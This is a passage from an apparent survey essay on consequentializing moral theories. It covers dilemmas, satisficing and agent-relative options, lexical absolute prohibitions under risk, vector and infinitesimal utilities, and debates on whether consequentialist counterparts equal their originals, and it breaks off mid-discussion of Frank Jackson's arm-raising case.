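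Suikkanen argues that we can reproduce verdicts about dilemmas in at least five ways, but only by making assumptions that have little else to support them. Take the idea that dilemmas come from incomparable values. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that if you go, she will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain. If keeping promises and preventing pain were incomparable, you would face a dilemma, but obviously you should stay away. We could say the two values are incomparable only in certain cases, but then we seem to be picking the cases we already regard as dilemmas.

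Another way to allow for dilemmas is to keep the utility function but change the rule for using it, so that an act is permissible only if its outcome reaches some fixed level. If everything David can do falls below that level, he is in a dilemma. But the rule also puts someone in a dilemma if she must either break Timothy's arm by letting go of a button or kill five billion people by continuing to press it, and most of us think she should let go. Lowering the level doesn't help, because there will always be one outcome just below it and another far below it.

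A third way adds impossible acts to the menu. If David's menu includes calling his wife and his friend at the same moment, that act outranks everything he can really do, so all his real options are wrong. The danger is that some impossible act would nearly always have been best, so nearly everyone would always be acting wrongly. We might include an impossible act only if the agent is to blame for making it impossible. This covers someone who recklessly makes incompatible promises, but not the heroine of *Sophie's Choice*, because someone else forces her to choose which of her children will die.

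A utility function can represent the judgement that one of Sophie's choices would be worse than the other, or that they would be equally bad, but not the judgement that she will have done something wrong even if she makes the better choice. As Sayre-McCord observes, this omission matters less if calling an act wrong has little bearing on what we decide or how we react.

### Permissions that change with the menu

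Brown suspects that dominance is the least intuitive of his conditions. It follows from the assumption that an outcome's value does not depend on what else is available. Theories that let people do less than the best often violate it.

One such theory is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. Brown compares two menus that have the worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂ in common:

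| World | Well-being | Menu with *w*₃ (cut-off 96) | Menu with *w*₄ (cut-off 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | 100 | permissible | permissible |
| *w*₂ | 80 | wrong | permissible |
| *w*₃ | 120 | permissible | – |
| *w*₄ | 60 | – | wrong |

When *w*₃ is available, *w*₁ is permissible and *w*₂ is wrong, so a matching utility function must give *w*₁ the higher number. When *w*₄ replaces *w*₃, both *w*₁ and *w*₂ are permissible, so the same function must also give them equal numbers, which contradicts the first requirement.

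No single ranking can match these permissions because the cut-off for what is good enough moves with the best alternative. Suppose instead that 80 units of well-being are always enough, and that people must do the best they can when no option reaches 80. Utility can then equal well-being up to 80 and stay at 80 above that. Maximising this function permits the right options on every menu.

The capped function also cannot distinguish supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, from acts that are just good enough. Many people think that bringing about 120 units is supererogatory when 80 would have been enough, but the capped function scores both acts at 80. If we leave the function uncapped and follow Peterson in permitting any act that is good enough, bringing about 120 units can count as supererogatory because it scores higher. A single function then contains all the information needed, but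 the agent no longer has to maximise it.

Other options depend on who bears the cost. In *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, Sider (1993) imagines that Gallant would enjoy a film but stays at home for no good reason. This may be foolish, but it isn't wrong. In a second case, Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use, and spitefully tears it up. Gallant loses the same pleasure, but now Goofus has acted wrongly. Under Sider's theory, self/other utilitarianism, an act is right unless some alternative is better both in total and for everyone other than the agent. If Gallant went to the film, that would be better in total but no better for anyone else, so he may stay at home. Giving Gallant the ticket would be better on both counts, so Goofus must do it.

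Brown shows that this theory also violates dominance. Suppose that you and a friend would each get one unit of pleasure from a film. If you can arrange for both of you to go, it is wrong to go alone, because going together is better in total (2 against 1) and better for your friend (1 against 0). Sending only your friend is permissible, since nothing would be better for her. But if there is only one ticket, you may use it yourself or give it away, because the total is 1 either way. The possibility of going together makes it wrong to go alone without making it wrong to send only your friend. (Brown counts an act as right if it is best on either measure, which is slightly different from Sider's rule, but the two agree here.)

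His last example is a view on which we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's, so an act is wrong only if some alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose we can give Ann 2 units of well-being, give Ann 1 unit, or give Bob 1 unit. Giving Ann 1 unit is wrong, because we could give her 2 and leave Bob no worse off. Giving Bob 1 unit is permissible. If we can no longer give Ann 2 units, giving her 1 is permissible too.

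### All or nothing

*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses a case from Joe Horton in which the conflict with dominance is sharpest. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one of them, or make the same sacrifice to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. If you could not save both, however, sacrificing your arms to save one would be permissible, even heroic.

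A utility function that matches the verdicts when you can save both must give the same number to doing nothing and saving both, and a lower number to saving only one. But if saving both becomes impossible, the same numbers make it wrong to save the one child you can.

Horton discusses a closely related problem. Suppose you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, but you won't save both because you dislike the other. Saving neither is permissible, while saving only one is wrong. If we ought always to do something permissible rather than something wrong, it seems that you ought to save neither. Horton thinks no good moral view would discourage you from saving the one. He argues that your willingness to give up your arms removes your excuse for doing nothing, so you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought at least to save one.

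This would give willing people a single ranking, with saving both at the top and saving neither at the bottom. But it has the odd consequence, which Horton recognises, that nobody who makes a sacrifice ever does more than duty requires, because anyone who makes one was willing to make it. Pummer adds that a person may be willing to give up his arms but end up keeping them. On Horton's view he acts wrongly, while someone who also keeps his arms but was never willing to give them up does not.

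Pummer would rather reject the principle that creates the problem. According to this principle, if saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, then someone who is not going to save both ought to save neither. This is very close to dominance if we treat an act you have ruled out as no longer an option. Pummer objects with a case in which, by dying in a pit of hot coals, you could save either a hundred children or the same hundred and another child's foot. You may refuse to die, and it is wrong to save the hundred without the foot. But it is absurd to conclude that if you won't save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you have a conditional permission to do the next best thing if you are not going to do the best.

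### Consistency in economics

Economists call dominance the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who would accept *x* but not *y* from a menu that contains both will never accept *y* from a menu that contains *x*. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow proved that if someone finds at least one acceptable item on every finite menu, her choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they maximise a complete and transitive ranking. For a single agent, this is Brown's result with "acceptable" in place of "permissible".

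Amartya Sen divided the requirement into two conditions, called α and β. Condition α requires that an acceptable item stay acceptable when other items are removed from the menu. For example, the fastest swimmer in a county must also be the fastest in her home town. Condition β requires that if two items are both acceptable on a small menu, adding more items cannot make only one of them unacceptable. If two swimmers tie for fastest in a town, either both are among the fastest in the county or neither is. As long as every menu contains something acceptable, α and β together are equivalent to the weak axiom.

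The satisficer, Sider's theory and the common view of Horton's case all satisfy α and violate β. In Horton's case, when you can save only one child, saving that child and doing nothing are both permissible. Once you can save both, saving only one is wrong because it lets the other die for no reason, but doing nothing is still permissible because it saves your arms. We could try to describe "saving one child when you could have saved two" as a different outcome from saving the only child you could, but whether outcomes may depend on which options are available is controversial.

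### Two rankings

Portmore's approach keeps the outcomes as they are and uses two rankings. One orders outcomes by how good they are for people other than the agent. The other orders them by total well-being, with the agent's well-being counting ten times as much as anyone else's. An act is permissible unless some alternative outranks it on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this Schefflerian utilitarianism and says that the ten is arbitrary.

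The extra weight allows for options that Sider's theory leaves out. In the case of the two painkillers, Sider's theory requires you to give them to the strangers, because that is better in total and better for others. On Portmore's theory you may keep them, because relieving your own pain scores 10 on the weighted total and relieving the strangers' pain scores 2.

Two rankings also give the common verdicts about Horton's case. Suppose each child's life is worth 100 units and your arms are worth 30, which count as 300 on the weighted total:

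| | Good for others | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Save one | 100 | −200 |
| Save both | 200 | −100 |

Saving both children is better than saving one on either measure, so it is wrong to save only one. Doing nothing is better than saving both on the weighted total but worse for others, so either choice is permissible. For the same reason, if you can save only one child, you may save that child or do nothing.

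We cannot turn these two rankings into one utility function. Neither doing nothing nor saving one child beats the other on both measures, so a single function would have to give them equal numbers. For the same reason, it would have to give equal numbers to doing nothing and saving both. Saving one and saving both would then have equal numbers too, although saving both is better on both measures. Sider noticed a similar feature of his own theory. He calls two acts "tied" when neither outranks the other, but warns that the word may be misleading, because A can be tied with B, and B with C, without A being tied with C.

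Adding the two measures together doesn't help either. If benefits to others count at half weight in the sum, doing nothing and saving both children each score 0, so both are permissible. But saving one scores −150, so it is wrong even when it is the only rescue you can make. And if giving up your arms would save somebody's foot as well as the two children, the rescue would score above 0 and become compulsory, though it seems just as optional as before.

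Suikkanen points out that we can combine two rankings into one by placing an outcome at least as high as another only when it is at least as high on both. But this ranking is incomplete, so no utility function can represent it, since any two real numbers can be compared. Brown considers letting consequentialists use incomplete rankings and permit every maximal outcome, meaning one that no alternative ranks above. That would accommodate theories that violate dominance, but we could no longer infer a theory's ranking from its verdicts, because two permissible acts might have outcomes that are equally good or incomparable.

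A person who respects these permissions can still have a utility function. Someone who always does what is best for others will give up his arms to save both children, or to save one if he can't save both. Someone who always maximises the weighted total will keep his arms. Both always act permissibly, because an act that ranks highest on one measure can't be beaten on both. Their choices fit different utility functions, and no single utility function represents the permission that covers them both.

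## Absolute prohibitions and the real numbers

Someone who thinks that killing is wrong however much good it would do can easily rank outcomes. She ranks an outcome higher if she kills fewer people in it, and compares welfare only when the number of killings is the same, much as we alphabetize two words by their second letters only when their first letters match. This ranking, called a lexical ordering, is complete and transitive, so as long as she has only one absolute duty, the patterns that ruled out a single ranking for dilemmas and options do not arise. Problems do arise when she is unsure whether an act will kill anyone.

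Many moral theories have this structure. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, mentions Kant's view that we must always keep our promises and Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. He also includes theories that have nothing to do with constraints, such as the view usually attributed to John Stuart Mill that intellectual pleasures are better than sensory ones, whatever the quantity of each.

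### Outcomes that are certain

Let *n* be the number of people the agent kills and *w* the total amount of welfare, which is zero or more. The following function ranks outcomes exactly as the ban does:

*u* = −*n* + *w*/(1 + *w*)

The fraction is 0 when there is no welfare, 0.5 when *w* is 1, and 0.99 when *w* is 99. It keeps rising as welfare increases but never reaches 1. Extra welfare therefore always improves an outcome, but no amount of it can make up for a killing. An outcome with no killings and no welfare has a utility of 0, while one with a single killing and a billion units of welfare has a utility just below 0. (Like Abe's function, this one lets the agent do the forbidden thing once to avoid doing it twice.)

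### Adding a chance of killing

Suppose that an act would raise welfare from 0 to 99 but has a chance *p* of killing someone. Its utility is 0.99 if nobody dies and −0.01 if somebody does, so its expected utility is 0.99 − *p*. Doing nothing carries no risk of killing anyone, leaves welfare at 0, and has a utility of 0. The risky act therefore has a higher expected utility than doing nothing even if the chance of killing someone is 98 per cent.

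It ranks the risky act higher whenever *w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), so with enough welfare at stake it recommends running any risk short of certainty. Huemer calls this attitude maximal risk tolerance. He objects that it makes an absolute ban pointless, since we are almost never certain that an act will violate the ban.

A larger penalty rules out the act in the example only when the chance of killing is high enough. If each killing counts as −1,000, the act is worse than doing nothing when that chance is 1 in 1,000, but still better when it is 1 in 2,000. Someone who refuses to run any risk of killing needs a function that always ranks such an act below doing nothing, however small the risk, and no real-valued function can do this.

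To see why, take three outcomes. Nobody is killed in *A* or *B*, but *A* contains slightly more welfare. In *C* the agent kills someone. She prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. If she refuses every chance of killing, then for every *p* above zero she must prefer *B* to a prospect that yields *C* with probability *p* and *A* otherwise:

(1 − *p*)*u*(*A*) + *pu*(*C*) < *u*(*B*)

This inequality fails whenever

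*p* < [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)] / [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*C*)].

The fraction on the right is greater than zero, because *A* is better than both *B* and *C*. So a small enough chance of killing is always acceptable under the function. If the utilities of *A*, *B* and *C* are 10, 9 and minus one million, any chance below about one in a million is acceptable.

Her preferences violate continuity, which requires some mixture of *A* and *C* to be exactly as good as *B*. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that no such mixture exists when an outcome is infinitely bad. Any mixture that gives *C* some chance is worse than *B*, and a mixture that gives *C* no chance is simply *A*, which is better than *B*. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, she cannot be maximising the expected value of any real-valued function.

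This argument applies only to people who refuse every chance of a violation. Peterson attributes that view to Nozick, but in the sentence he quotes, Nozick only asks how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm would itself violate a person's rights. Huemer notes that Nozick, in a footnote, comes close to withdrawing his absolutism. Lee-Stronach observes in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a ban on acts that are certain to kill does not logically imply anything about acts that might kill. An absolutist therefore has to decide how to extend her view to risk. Refusing every chance of a violation is the most obvious way, but there are others.

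### Debreu's result

She might instead give up on averages and assign a real number directly to each prospect, in any way that preserves her ordering. Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, showed that this is impossible for a lexical ordering of two quantities that both vary continuously. The result holds even when she knows exactly what each act will lead to.

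Suppose, for example, that a man ranks outcomes first by how little pain he inflicts and then by how much welfare there is, and that pain can take any value on a continuous scale. For each amount of pain, a utility function must give the outcome with one unit of welfare a higher number than the outcome with none, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different amounts of pain cannot overlap, because every outcome with less pain ranks above every outcome with more. Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 1/2 or 17/40, so there must be a different fraction for every possible amount of pain. But there are not enough fractions, because all the fractions can be arranged in an endless list, with a first, a second and so on, and no such list can include every point on a continuous scale.

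Killings come in whole numbers, which we *can* list, so each number of killings can have its own interval of utilities. In the function above, outcomes with no killings have utilities from 0 up to 1, outcomes with one killing from −1 up to 0, and so on.

Under risk, the agent again faces a continuous quantity, because the chance of killing someone can be any number from 0 to 1. If she ranks prospects first by this chance and then by welfare, Debreu's argument applies to the chances just as it did to the amounts of pain. No real-valued function can represent her ranking of all prospects, although one can represent her ranking of any finite list of them.

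### Infinite disutility

Giving a killing a utility of minus infinity causes a problem, which Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates with a doctor choosing between three medicines for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three cure the disease, but each might trigger a fatal reaction, with a chance of 20 per cent for one medicine, 1 per cent for another and 1 in 100 million for the last. The doctor should obviously give the patient the safest one.

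If a death has a utility of minus infinity, however, so does any positive chance of a death, because multiplying infinity by a positive number leaves it infinite. All three medicines then have the same expected utility, so the doctor may choose any of them. He may even give the patient nothing, since certain death is no worse on this scale than a tiny chance of it. Two deaths also have the same utility as one.

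Infinite disutility violates independence as well as continuity. A doctor would rather cure a patient without causing a headache than cure him and cause one. But if we add the same tiny chance of death to both prospects, they become equally good.

### Vectors and infinitesimals

In 1954, Melvin Hausner found a better substitute, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered. Each outcome gets a vector, which is a list of numbers in a fixed order. A death might have the vector (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). We compare outcomes by their first numbers and use the second only to break ties. For a prospect, we average the first numbers and the second numbers separately.

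This solves the doctor's problem. The three medicines have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and doing nothing has (−1, 0), so the safest medicine ranks best. But a death is still worse than any number of headaches, because even a billion headaches have a utility of (0, −1,000,000,000), which ranks above (−1, 0).

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem as follows. An agent's preferences between prospects satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a vector of some finite length for each outcome such that

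*L* ≿ *M* exactly when the expected vector of *L* is lexically at least as high as that of *M*.

If a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, one number per outcome is enough to represent them. Someone who violates only continuity must have a lexical ordering of some kind.

The numbers in these vectors carry less information than ordinary utilities. As before, we may change the scale and zero point of each position in the vector. We may also add any multiple of the first number to the second, since the second matters only when two prospects have the same first number. A death could therefore be (−1, 0), (−1, −1000) or (−1, 1000) without changing how any two prospects compare. This fits the absolutist's view that the question of how many headaches a death is worth has no answer.

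Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the vectors must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is a single kind of infinitely bad outcome and preferences between all the other prospects satisfy continuity. The two numbers are the probability of avoiding the infinitely bad outcome and the expected utility of everything else. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves that a more complicated vector representation still exists for the preferences of someone who also rejects completeness, perhaps because she thinks some absolute duties are incomparable.

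With infinitesimals, we can again assign a single number to each outcome. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No real number is infinitesimal, because if you add any positive real number to itself enough times, the total exceeds 1. But some larger number systems contain infinitesimals, and *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes utilities in these systems alongside Hausner's vectors.

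Let ε be a positive infinitesimal and let the utility of an outcome be −*n* + ε*w*. An act with a chance *p* of killing one person then has an expected utility of −*p* + ε*w*. For real values of *p* and *w*, this ranks prospects just as the vectors do. Like a normal utility function, it assigns each outcome one number, and the agent maximises the average. Welfare could outweigh an infinitesimal chance of killing, since five units of welfare would offset a chance of 5ε. But the chance of causing a fatal road accident is a positive real number, so no finite amount of welfare can outweigh it.

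### How tiny risks swamp welfare

Suppose your friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. There is a 1 in 100 million chance that you will kill someone on the way. In Martin Smith's version of the case, the drive has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0), and leaving your friend in pain has an expected utility of (0, −1). You must therefore stay at home, even if the drive could relieve a billion headaches. Using infinite disutility or infinitesimals instead has the same implication.

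Staying at home also carries some chance of causing a death, since your friend might drive to the pharmacy himself with a headache and have an accident. You would then have to work out which of two tiny chances was smaller. Two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of a violation, so the first numbers almost always determine the choice, regardless of welfare.

We could make sense of this by treating the first numbers as the agent's whole utility function. *VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay on how to interpret the theorem, suggests that real-valued utilities should represent only the strongest preferences at stake in a given context. Indifference then means "not caring enough to sacrifice likelihoods of important things". On this reading, an absolutist has an ordinary utility function, but it leaves out welfare.

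A stricter absolutist might forbid every act that has any chance of violating a duty, instead of choosing the act with the smallest chance. Huemer points out that, at any time, you might have made a promise you have forgotten, and whatever you do now might break it. On this view an absolute duty to keep promises makes every act wrong, which Lee-Stronach calls the Paralysis Problem. Similarly, if it is wrong to run any risk of punishing an innocent person, courts can never punish anyone.

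Lexical views about goods have the same difficulty. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. But almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if you train them and pay them to try. Huemer infers that, on this view, someone who cares about every such chance should give all her charitable donations to the arts and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living.

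### What the absolutist can say

Most people would drive to the pharmacy to relieve a headache, even with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone on the way. Many also believe that killing someone is worse than any number of headaches, and that each person's headache matters as much as anyone else's. No real-valued expected utility function fits all three views. If relieving one headache is worth that risk, a death is at most 100 million times as bad as a headache. If every headache counts the same, 100,000,001 headaches are worse than a death.

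Huemer would give up the belief that a killing is worse than any number of headaches. He suggests giving a constraint a large but finite weight *W*, so that a chance *p* of violating it has a weight of *p* × *W*. If killing someone is as bad as a billion headaches, and the drive is as bad as ten, you should drive to relieve eleven headaches but not one. This is a moderate form of deontology, on which rights are very important but extreme circumstances can override them. Huemer doubts that there is any evidence for a stronger form. Judith Jarvis Thomson would disagree. Martin Smith reports that she thinks it "obviously true" that lives take priority over headaches.

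Others keep the priority of lives but deny that each extra headache adds the same disutility. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, favour an upper bound on the total value of trivial things. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, likewise argue that absolutists can answer their critics within orthodox expected utility theory. For example, the first headache might have a disutility of 1, the second might add 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, so that the total stays below 2 however many there are. If a death has a disutility of one million, no number of headaches can be as bad as a death, but you may run a risk of death of just under one in a million to prevent the first headache.

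This function is real-valued, satisfies continuity and allows the drive. Martin Smith objects that it places different values on different people's well-being. If seven other people already have headaches that you can't relieve, your friend's headache adds only 1/128 to the total. The drive is worse than that, at 0.01, so you should stay at home. Since millions of people have headaches at any moment, you should never make the drive, unless we leave out the people you can't help. But then an outcome's utility depends on what you can do about it.

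This is a serious problem for the bounded approach, because most of us think we can ignore strangers whom our choice doesn't affect. Barrington (2022) shows in *Deontological decision theory* that, given some modest further assumptions, this principle is incompatible with the claim that some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another.

An absolutist can also keep the lexical ordering and defend it against the charge of incoherence. Lee-Stronach proves that no theory can give satisfactory verdicts about risk if its absolute prohibitions depend only on each act's own prospect. Such a theory has to permit some small risks, and enough of these can add up to a risk it forbids. But an absolutist theory can also compare an act with its alternatives, for example by forbidding any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing. The vector ranking does this. It permits a risk of killing when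 every alternative is riskier, so the agent always has a permissible option. That answers the Paralysis Problem, but she still can't drive to the pharmacy if staying at home carries even a slightly lower risk of killing someone.

She could permit the drive by narrowing the absolute ban to cover only intentional killing. According to the doctrine of double effect, there is a morally important difference between harm that we intend and harm that we merely foresee. She can then drive to the pharmacy without any chance of violating the ban, provided she knows that she doesn't intend to kill anyone. Unlike a rule that ignores chances below some threshold, this lets her refuse every risk of a violation and still live a normal life.

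In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Michael Smith and Frank Jackson doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. The absolutist could reply by restricting the ban to conscious intentions. Huemer thinks a worse problem is that we can be sure we intend to harm a person but unsure whether he is innocent. A judge who sends a defendant to prison certainly intends to punish him, but she can't be certain that he is guilty.

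The absolutist might say that the judge violates the ban only if she intends to punish the defendant *as* an innocent man. But that would also excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. He could say that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Defenders of double effect want to condemn him, so they have to consider how likely he thought it was that his victims were innocent. Their doctrine permits driving to the pharmacy, but it doesn't specify how sure the judge must be that the defendant is guilty before she punishes him.

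## The same verdicts for different reasons

Abe's −10/−1 function gives the common verdict about his promise but leaves out his reason for keeping it, which is that he gave his word.

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder grants that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts, and asks why anyone should adopt the counterpart. He finds three arguments in the literature. Portmore argues that the counterpart is more attractive than the original because it keeps an appealing idea that the original gives up. Dreier argues that the two are the same theory in different notation. Colyvan, Cox and Steele recommend the counterpart only because it is useful.

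Portmore and Dreier can't both be right, although philosophers often treat these arguments as a joint case. If the two theories are the same, neither can be more attractive than the other. The argument from usefulness is compatible with either view, and with consequentialism being false.

### The compelling idea

What this literature calls the Compelling Idea is that you may always bring about the best outcome. Philippa Foot thought this idea explained why utilitarianism troubles even people who reject it. It never seems right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one, yet a deontologist who forbids killing one person to save five appears to do that.

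Abe appears to do it too, since one broken promise is better than two. Portmore can hold on to both the idea and the verdict only if "best" is relative to the agent. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is then best relative to Abe, but not relative to a bystander.

Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, doubts that "best relative to" someone means anything familiar. We know what it is for an outcome to be good, and what it is for an outcome to be good *for* someone. But keeping the promise might be worse overall and, because it makes Abe miserable, worse for him too, yet it would still have to be best *relative to* him. In a passage that Paul Hurley quotes in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Schroeder admits that "this is where I get lost". If he doesn't understand the notion, he can't find the idea that one may always do what is best in that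 sense appealing. He had already argued against Portmore, in *Not So Promising After All* (2006), that making goodness relative to the evaluator does not preserve the idea that one may always do what is best.

*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* replies that "good relative to Abe" means good from Abe's point of view. Portmore instead drops the word "good" and speaks of the outcome that the agent has most reason to prefer, which is easier to understand. Dreier finds it plausible that I should prefer my children's safety to your children's, and that you should prefer the reverse. Similarly, Abe should perhaps blame himself more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs, and this would give him a reason to prefer keeping his own.

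The new version also explains what utilitarians and egoists have in common. Both think you may do whatever leads to the outcome you ought to prefer, and they disagree only about which outcome that is. But the thought that troubled Foot was about better and worse states of affairs, and the one you ought to prefer may not be the better one. For example, a parent who rightly prefers her own child's safety may be preferring the worse state of affairs.

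Andrew Schroeder is willing to grant that the idea is attractive and that the rewritten theory keeps it, but he objects that the rewriting may lose something equally attractive. A contractualist, for example, thinks that acts are right or wrong because of what people could agree to, and finds this explanation appealing in itself. Frances Kamm bases constraints on people's inviolable status. Nothing we do can change that status, so a ranking of outcomes can only count violations against an outcome, which is different from valuing inviolability.

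The values in the new theory may also be hard to believe. If I must not lie now even to prevent many lies of my own next week, my present lie has to be far worse, relative to me, than those later lies. Portmore could answer that the compelling idea justifies accepting such values. Schroeder sees no way to settle this disagreement, and concludes that Portmore is offering non-consequentialists a helpful suggestion that they are free to decline.

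### Who can keep the idea

Non-consequentialists may be able to accept a consequentialist's ranking of outcomes and keep their own moral reasons. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, points out that once Portmore has worked out a ranking, his opponents can accept it too. Suppose a Kantian thinks that lying is always wrong because it is disrespectful. She can accept the ranking that puts outcomes in which she tells a lie at the bottom, and so agree that one may always bring about the highest-ranked outcome, while still thinking that disrespect is what makes lying wrong.

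(Sachs says that this follows from "the transitivity of consistency", but consistency isn't transitive. "It is raining" is consistent with "it is Tuesday", which is consistent with "it is not raining". His argument works for a different reason, which is that the Kantian's theory makes no claims about how outcomes rank. He recognises that it does not work for theories like W. D. Ross's, which do make such claims. Their supporters would have to replace them with something like a list of commandments that gives the same verdicts.)

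Portmore can exclude the Kantian by strengthening the idea to say that an act is permissible *because* of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome, which the Kantian has to deny. But Sachs doubts that this stronger version is what draws people to consequentialism. If Jones stalks an innocent person and kills him in cold blood, consequentialists can correctly say that he acted wrongly, but they seem to give the wrong reason when they say it was because of the state of affairs his act led to.

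Portmore defends the stronger version by arguing that whenever we act intentionally, we aim to make the world go a certain way. Even a runner whose only aim is to run aims at a world in which she runs. It is then natural to suppose that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for wanting the things we aim at.

In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) accepts that this picture makes the idea compelling, but argues that consequentializers have to give it up. He compares action with belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you may have a reason to visit a hypnotist, but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe it. A reward is the wrong kind of reason for a belief, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. Few people find it compelling that you may always believe whatever it would be best to believe. The same idea about action is compelling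 only if an act, unlike a belief, is nothing more than a way of producing an outcome.

Keeping a promise or respecting a right seems to be more than a way to bring about an outcome. It also seems to be a response to a promise already made or a right someone already has. If so, the fact that I promised could count directly against breaking my promise, however good the results would be. Muñoz calls this a responsive reason.

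Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think you may not push him, although one death is a better result than five. To agree, a consequentializer has to count the killing itself as bad, and as worse than letting someone die to save five others. Muñoz argues that if acts are only ways of producing outcomes, killing and letting die do not differ in any way that could make killing worse.

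He imagines a villain who can make people vanish at will. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and he saves them by making a sixth person vanish. In another case, all six are about to vanish, and he can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but he killed someone in the first and only let someone die in the second.

A consequentializer can reply that one outcome contains a killing and the other doesn't, since outcomes in the broad sense include the act. Muñoz objects that this assumes the difference it is supposed to explain. A better reply is that the two histories differ, because the sixth person was under threat in only one of them. Muñoz thinks that anyone who says this has admitted responsive reasons. That doesn't follow, since the consequentializer can say that the past matters only by affecting how whole histories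 rank. But the consequentializer then needs a new argument that the past can't also matter directly, because the simple picture of action no longer provides one.

A utility function over histories can still give the villain's two acts different numbers, but these points cast doubt on the claim that a person who adopts the function has a more attractive theory than her original one.

### One theory or two notations

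Dreier doesn't need the compelling idea, because he thinks that only a theory's verdicts matter. He discusses John Rawls's view that equality doesn't make an outcome good but helps make it right to bring that outcome about. Someone else might say that equality is a good feature of an outcome and that we should bring the outcome about for that reason. The two would soon discover that they disagreed only about the word "good". Dreier suspects that this is true of all such disagreements, because we have no idea of a good outcome separate from our idea of what to choose.

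Andrew Schroeder replies that many deontologists do have one. In an example he takes from Robert Nozick, we ought to maximise the happiness of all living beings, but may never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and a gain to one animal can make up for a loss to another, while the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. So someone who holds this view has a good reason to say that only happiness makes outcomes better here, and that the constraint is a separate matter.

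Dreier might answer that most deontologists would allow a killing to avert a catastrophe, which suggests that constraints have weights and can go into the same sum as happiness. But Kamm treats the exception as part of the constraint. On her view, if we may kill one person only to save at least fifty, each of us has an absolute right not to be killed to save fewer. A heavy weight and an absolute right with a built-in limit can give the same verdicts. Dreier and his critics disagree about whether they are the same view, so he can't settle the question by pointing to the verdicts.

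His comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit also has an awkward consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to "Kantianize" a theory. On one reading of Kant, acts are right because they show proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as Bentham's. In general, suppose acts are right on one theory because they are F, and on another because they are G. As long as it is possible that acts are F exactly when they are G, we can add that assumption to the first theory, which then gives the same verdicts as the second.

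Dreier accepts that translation works in every direction, and he thinks this is why the distinction between consequentialists and their opponents is empty. But it also makes his earlier claim that common-sense moralists, like everyone else, "are out to maximize the good" less significant, because by the same reasoning everyone is equally out to respect humanity. He needs a further reason to prefer the consequentialist notation, and he says that it is useful.

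Hurley describes "deontologizing" a theory, a translation he thinks is more natural than consequentializing. We take whatever makes outcomes better according to the theory and treat it as a reason for acting. An egoist, for example, becomes someone who thinks that we should do the act supported by the best reasons, and that the only good reasons are facts about one's own welfare.

Hurley uses this to argue that the compelling idea conflates two claims. Almost nobody would deny that you may always do the best *act*, but deontologists do deny that you may always bring about the best *outcome*. He quotes Thomas Nagel's observation that when someone breaks a constraint to get a good result, things will be better, but that person will have done something worse. We can understand this without the notion of good relative to a person. Abe's best act is to keep his promise, even though a world with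 fewer broken promises is better.

This is a problem for Portmore, but Dreier should welcome it as one more translation. A case of Frank Jackson's, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is a more direct problem for Dreier. If I raise both arms, the results will be wonderful; if I raise neither, or only the right, they will be acceptable; and if I raise only the left, they will be dreadful. I am free to raise both, but I know that if I raise my left arm, I won't raise my right.

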